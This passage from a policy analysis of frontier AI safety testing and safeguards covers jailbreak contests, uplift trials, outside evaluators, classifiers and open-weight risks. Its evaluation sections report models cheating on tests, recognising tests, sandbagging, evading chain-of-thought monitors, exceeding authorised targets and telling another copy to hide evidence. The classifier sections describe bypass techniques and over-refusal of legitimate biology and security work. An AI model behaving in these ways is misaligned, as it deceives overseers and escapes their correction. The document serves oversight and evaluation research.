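Attacks from the contest that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A provider that tests a new model with attacks collected against weaker models will therefore overestimate its security.

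The rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers usually lack, but they had only one turn to influence the agent. The contest also provides little evidence about weapons advice, because hijacking someone else's agent is a different problem from persuading a chatbot to answer a forbidden question. An earlier contest on the same platform, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), covered a wider range of misuse, including malicious code and violent content. The AI Security Institute, which took part, counts 62,000 vulnerabilities from that contest.

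### Trials of whether AI helps novices

A successful jailbreak shows that someone can get an answer, but not that the answer would help them do harm. Uplift trials address this by giving one group access to AI, giving a similar group only the internet, and comparing what each achieves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions,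 and assessors did not know who was in which group.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result shows no benefit from AI, but it is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with a larger share of them reaching 21 of the 22 stages the researchers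 tracked.

The participants' records suggest why the benefit was modest. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn from a video.

AI seems to help much more with planning. In the AI Security Institute's own study, non-experts wrote step-by-step laboratory instructions, called protocols, for recovering a virus. The odds of a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. If 20% of the internet group had written a workable protocol, for example, 54% of the AI group would have done so, which is 2.7 times as many people rather than 4.7. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also tested only work done on a computer. Ten novices without a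 scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks.

A provider can't determine from either kind of trial alone how much its model adds to the risk. Planning studies leave out the manual work that most people in the laboratory trial failed at, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The trial's 39 sessions also took about twice the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A provider can't run such a trial for every release, so it has to rely on quicker tests and run an occasional trial to check whether those tests predict its results.

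### Why a dangerous model can pass

A low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model, without changing the model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost ten percentage points. The improved set-up reached a 25% success rate after processing only 13% as much text as the original set-up needed. If a provider's risk tier began at 30%, a model that scored 25% in a careless test could belong in that tier. Limits on computing have a similar effect, and the AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that raising them changes how difficult a task agents can solve.

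Scores can also be too high because a model remembers test material from its training, which is why OpenAI (2026) also tested GPT-6 Astra on software flaws from June to August 2026. Models may also cheat. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A score obtained by cheating overstates the ability being tested, but the cheating may reveal a worrying tendency. Testers can detect it only if they read what the model did as well as its score.

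Memory is a greater problem in tests of tendencies, because a model can learn how to behave in one familiar situation without becoming safer elsewhere. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. Less than four weeks later, the AI Security Institute found that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

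Both results can be correct because the tests differ, but the second makes it hard to treat the 0% result as evidence of general restraint. OpenAI had already qualified the 0% result on 9 September, six days after the release, by adding to its system card an explanation of how the test related to Astra's training and a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

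Evaluators probably worry most that models increasingly recognise tests. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. The measured rate will be 5.9% if it recognises 41% of tests but only 1% if it recognises 90%, so the model will look much safer even though its behaviour in real tasks is the same.

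Evaluators usually detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, which shows only what the model writes down. Apollo therefore warned, in a passage quoted by Forkast, that fewer written signs of recognition in GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the awareness is "less visible to evaluators". METR (2026) said in its assessment of the same model that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

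This makes good results hard to trust, though bad ones are still alarming. Evaluators need evidence that a model could not easily influence, and the latest system card is not encouraging on this point. According to Mowshowitz's account of it, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests is better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI reports that the two models performed similarly on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores amount to a decline, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. That inference seems reasonable, though nobody has measured how much test recognition changed these scores.

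A model might also deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this when told to, but an automated search of more than 2,700 of its test transcripts found no model that wrote that it intended to underperform. The search could not rule out sandbagging that leaves no written trace, so ordinary results are harder to interpret. For example, GPT-6.2's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and an outsider can't tell from the scores alone whether the cause was a small loss of ability, chance, extra refusals or sandbagging.

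Developers and evaluators have several countermeasures:

- **Brief extra training.** The Code lists fine-tuning among the ways to counter both weak elicitation and sandbagging. If a little training on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the original score was too low.
- **Realistic tests.** Testers can build scenarios from copies of real work. A model should find it harder to distinguish these from real work than to recognise an invented scenario.
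- **Changes inside the model.** Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, according to pytholic (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Testing*. Testers can then see whether the model behaves worse when those signals are weak.
- **Detectors of sandbagging.** The AI Security Institute trained programs to recognise it from a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complex task with tools.

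Each of these methods can fail, and a model that recognises a task as a copy of real work may behave as carefully as in any other test. METR therefore puts considerable weight on how developers' own staff use a model day to day. Monitoring of such use had already revealed incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But METR also points out that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether a model is evading such monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

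## Independent testing by outside evaluators

A provider has an interest in finding its own model safe, and its testers can also make honest mistakes that nobody else notices. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In May, a review by METR (2026) found the evidence for this conclusion inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about its staff's use of the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

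The Act lets providers test models using only their own staff. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk before release, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or they can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they can release the model without outside testing, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much to allow. In the earlier example, the provider's middle estimate was €90 million a year and its limit was €100 million. Adding 10% for the missing test would raise the estimate to €99 million, still within the limit, but adding 20% would raise it to €108 million and put it over.

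### Who counts as independent

Under the Code, an evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its affiliates, and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The evaluator also needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information. The signatory must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report.

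A subsidiary clearly fails this test. A firm that gets most of its income from one provider presumably fails too, but the Code neither prohibits payment nor specifies what share of income creates dependence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is more specific. It would exclude evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or that accept payment that depends on their findings.

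The consulting firm Accenture is a difficult case. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If much of that work involves Claude, Accenture would fail the Forum's condition on other business and might also fail the Code's test.

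Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the provider for access to its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that this can put evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that might damage the relationship. A more workable reading of "operational dependence" than the literal one is that the provider must not be able to punish an evaluator for its conclusions. The literal reading could disqualify nearly everyone who tests unreleased models, which can't be what the drafters meant.

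Government institutes avoid the problem of fees because taxpayers fund them. They may also know more about some threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment can be particularly helpful in classified areas where providers lack data or expertise. But the UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it has the legal power to evaluate a model itself.

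### What evaluators can see

Under the Code, providers must give outside evaluators the same kinds of resources as their own testers, such as computing power, engineering support and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Depending on the test, evaluators may also need the model's chain of thought, its internal signals, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier test results.

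*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. It matches these levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate", which covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the provider tells them | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
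| Black-box (best practice) | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the chain of thought or with safeguards off | Basic facts, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Grey-box (state of the art) | Also see token probabilities and some internal signals, and fine-tune the model | Details of the provider's own test methods and safeguards | Significant jumps in ability |
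| White-box (more innovative) | Also inspect and change the model's internal signals in full | Full internal test reports and red-team transcripts | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Deeper access to a model can save evaluators a lot of work. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who also sees token probabilities can multiply them to calculate the probability of that exact wording directly, though not of every other wording with the same meaning. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

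Providers have reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on the provider's servers, using temporary accounts and recording everything evaluators do. These measures take staff time, but providers already have to manage similar risks with their own employees. Security is therefore a better reason to supervise access than to refuse it.

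Evaluators have often had less than the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can look for obvious weaknesses but can rarely design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. Starting earlier gives them more time, but the model may change substantially before release.

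### Testing after release

The Code has separate rules for testing once a model is on the market. Unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This access includes the chain of thought where available. Signatories publish the criteria for choosing among applicants and may not train their models on the tests without the evaluators' permission.

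Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators through legal action, such as suing them, or technical measures, such as closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

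Under that procedure, the signatory can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. For example, if an evaluator reported a weakness on Monday 7 September 2026, the evaluator could publish by 19 October, ignoring public holidays. The signatory can delay publication longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. This exception is sensible for a working attack that nobody has yet blocked, but would be much harder to justify for an embarrassing test score.

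The protection has two large gaps. The Code includes it in the measure on access after release but has no equivalent for evaluators who test a model beforehand. It also seems to cover only evaluators the signatory has selected, so a university researcher who finds a weakness through an ordinary customer account could still lose the account or receive a legal threat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes these risks and the resulting calls for a safe harbour, which would protect researchers who test models in good faith.

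A safe harbour with published rules would also protect testers the company did not choose, who may be the most likely to investigate problems it would prefer to leave unexamined. Companies can reasonably worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. The Code's conditions on data, disruption and threats answer most of that concern because they restrict what testers do, whoever they are. But a company's promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test affects, so full protection would require legislation.

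### What outside tests found in 2026

The clearest example of an outside test that changed a model is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, had 15 business days between receiving access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November, counting both dates. The model was released four days later. SecureBio tested versions with full safeguards, a version with the biological filters switched off, and one with no biological safeguards.

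SecureBio asked OpenAI's models for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the fault. It would have mattered if someone had bypassed the filters, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio does not report any delay to the release.

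METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was less conclusive. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the human working time needed for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

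| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It independently concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review the published account and to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

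According to OpenAI's system card, the AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning. But the Institute reported Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations only after the model's release. Access after release is meant to produce findings like this, but by then customers are already using the model.

It is hard to establish how often companies act on such findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. The study counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding, so the figure probably understates how much companies fix. It does show that the public can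 rarely check whether companies have acted.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a model through an interface reveals little about how a company monitors the copies it uses internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work in the company's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

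That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement with METR in October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive information and soon used it.

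METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the argument. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

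Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the conclusions. A simpler remedy for the EU is to let the AI Office see the information withheld from the public. The Code already requires signatories to include available outside reports in the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. Signatories could avoid this limit by writing an exception for the AI Office into every contract with an evaluator, and the AI Office should ask them to do so.

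### Too few evaluators, and who should pay them

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) found that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Suppose ten providers each release two models a year that need outside tests for all four compulsory risks. At 20 business days each, those 80 tests would keep about seven specialist teams busy all year. But if five providers planned releases for the same month, they would need 20 teams at once. Even a provider that began its search early might then find no evaluator, and could use the Code's exception. The AI Office could guard against abuse by checking when the search began and whether the provider offered evaluators realistic time and access.

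New funding should increase the capacity for outside evaluation, but it won't necessarily improve the quality. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how to conduct outside assessments, what they should cover or how to disclose the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For instance, a company could cite a narrow test as proof of general safety. This would be harder if the evaluator's conclusions were published with details of how much access and time it had and which questions it left unanswered.

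Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Such ties could make an evaluator more inclined to find danger, while dependence on a company could make it less so. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, is better than looking for one that everyone trusts.

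Payment is harder to settle because the companies have most of the money. They could pay into a common fund and let another body choose the evaluator, so that no evaluator would lose income by reporting problems. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled funding system exists. A legal duty to undergo audits would help with evaluators' dependence on companies for access. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's safety requirements. Under such a rule, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can't stop having audits, but it can hire a different auditor the next year.

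## Safeguards against misuse

Article 55 requires providers to reduce the serious risks that their tests reveal, but does not specify how. Signatories to the European Commission's Code of Practice must use safeguards that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how they release the model. The Code's examples of such pressure are jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards.

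The Code lists types of safeguard but sets no minimum success rate, so each provider has to justify its own choices in its Model Report. Whether a safeguard is strong enough depends heavily on who holds the model's weights.

### Training data and trained refusals

A person with some laboratory training might ask a hosted model how to make a respiratory virus spread more easily. The provider's first chance to prevent this misuse is when it chooses the training data. If it leaves out research on enhancing viruses, the model may lack the information to give a useful answer.

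*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document that contained fewer than two. This search needed little computing and kept about 92% of the documents without further review. A small language model could then read the rest and remove those about dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

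The strictest version skipped the second check and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about risky biology that had no answer choices. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

However, filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it. In the virus example, a model with web search might find the missing papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that explains a paper and corrects a novice's mistakes adds more than a search engine does.

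Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate users want. *Deep Ignorance* discarded whole documents, many of them harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead, which loses less useful material. It also finds that a developer could reteach a filtered model the dual-use material with reasonable effort, for example to make a version for approved researchers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can work at all for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

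Even if the model can explain how to enhance the virus, its refusal training may prevent it from answering. Such training usually stops people who ask plainly, but is a weak defence against those who disguise what they want. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, a model without any outside filter refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts.

### Classifiers

Providers therefore add classifiers, which are smaller models that check the conversation and can stop an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers on both sides of the line, and further programs translate, reword and disguise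 them. Anthropic trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The answer classifier rescores the answer after every token, so it can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from its training, compared with the 14% mentioned above. It increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks are weak evidence about this version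 because they were aimed at the stricter prototype.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways past the earlier classifiers. Attackers split a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces, or got the model to answer in code words that a classifier reading only the answer could not interpret. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

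Anthropic's remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It caught more attacks but needed 50% more compute. The team then added a first check called a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to signals the main model already computes while writing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 380,000 operations per token, whereas a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. Only the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go on to the full classifier.

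The table compares four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Real users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
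| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and convincing. If the earlier design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest would add less than 1%. The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the earlier design's breach rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 breaches in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Wrongful refusals fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but most of that improvement did not come from the new architecture, since the 2026 team's own build of the earlier design had a wrongful refusal rate of only 0.073%.

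Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in 1,736 hours of paid attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. A classifier like this would probably stop the amateur asking about the virus, but a provider should not rely on it to stop a patient professional.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

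Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, a weaker model usually answers instead and the user sees a notice. Flagged questions about biology and chemistry currently go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. Fable models also hand over some questions about developing advanced AI. They block attempts to extract their reasoning without passing them to another model. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, which closes some of the gap that data filtering leaves.

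The person asking about the virus would therefore reach Opus 5, which has its own safeguards. Even if those failed, the answer would come from a model less able to help. A student whose innocent question was flagged would still get a decent answer, so Anthropic can make the classifiers stricter.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material inside this margin, which is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

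Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Amazon researchers had got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts routine coding more often.

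If Anthropic's account is right, a minor bypass took a model off the market for almost three weeks, partly because there was no agreed way to judge its severity. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. A common scale would help the AI Office, which has to decide what "sufficiently robust" means. Providers could then state which level of jailbreak their safeguards should withstand.

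### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It catches 95 dangerous requests, misses 5, and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct.

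| Share of harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 1 in 401 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

These figures assume that the classifier still catches 95 dangerous requests in every row. In practice, a provider that makes a classifier less sensitive to avoid false alarms will usually miss more dangerous requests. Human review also scales poorly. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about 21 weeks of full-time work to check the 10,095 alarms in the example. A single alarm is also very poor evidence against a user, because only 95 of those 10,095 alarms come from dangerous requests.

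False alarms fall mostly on people who work near the forbidden subjects, so their rate can be far higher than the 0.1% average. Suppose biologists send 20,000 of the 10 million requests and receive half of the 10,000 false alarms. A quarter of their requests would then fail, compared with one in 2,000 for everyone else. They could reasonably conclude that the model was useless for their work, despite the low overall rate.

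Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could then ask about laboratory results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

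Better training data can only partly help the classifier judge professional work, because the harmful and beneficial versions of a task may look identical. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning an attack can describe the work as vaccine research, and the request may contain nothing that contradicts this.

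Security researchers face a similar problem. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to allow debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works. They block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems, and the development of working attacks, although professionals do both every day. The stated reason is that only context, such as who is asking and with whose permission, distinguishes the legitimate cases.

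Anthropic defends its caution by weighing the inconvenience against a possible catastrophe. It adds that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. This is a fair argument for a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts, especially in cybersecurity, because defenders who can't use the best model may fail to fix flaws that attackers find by other means.

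### Checking who is asking

When the wording of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate, a provider can check who is making it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI started extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and helps analyse software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI released a limited preview of a successor in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

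Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations. For newer versions, security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes.

If the biologists in the example moved to a vetted service, the general classifier would raise about 5,000 fewer false alarms without becoming less strict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing it. Those users would benefit from the model's ability to use whatever information it is given, which is a weakness when an attacker supplies the papers.

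But an identity check does not show how someone will use the model. Verified researchers can misuse their access, or criminals can steal their accounts. Vetting also favours people at well-known institutions over independent researchers, small laboratories and applicants whose documents are hard to check. The Code mentions vetted access as a possible safeguard but includes no criteria for choosing users and no right of appeal, so providers decide who gets access. Applicants in the EU would benefit if providers published their criteria and gave reasons for refusal, which would take little effort.

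Account history can help detect misuse by users who haven't applied for special access. A person whose request fails will often try again. If the classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, but will also set off about 19 alarms. An ordinary user who sends 50 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of setting off three or more. Repeated alarms are therefore much stronger evidence of misuse than a single alarm, though a virologist without vetted access could produce the same pattern.

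Anthropic says it considers a range of "account trust signals" for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. To make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, it also charges for some categories of requests that its Fable classifiers block before any answer appears. Honest users also pay when the classifiers block their requests in those categories by mistake.

Providers can warn repeat offenders, restrict them or close their accounts, and can search past conversations for misuse that the classifiers missed. These measures stop careless users and give the provider material for improving its classifiers, but determined users open new accounts, spread their questions across several providers or download an open-weight model.

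### When anyone can download the weights

Most of these layers don't apply to an open-weight model. The person with the virus question can run the model without classifiers, has no account for the developer to close, and leaves no record with the developer. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights, which people can change.

A model's refusals are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20 to use, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally, for instance when a company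 adapts a model to its own documents.

Refusal training fails so easily because it mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. A model trained on filtered data has less knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained their models on 305 million tokens of text about risky biology, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. In almost every test, the filtered models resisted this retraining better than models protected only by later training. Earlier methods had generally failed within several hundred adjustments. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous subjects. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

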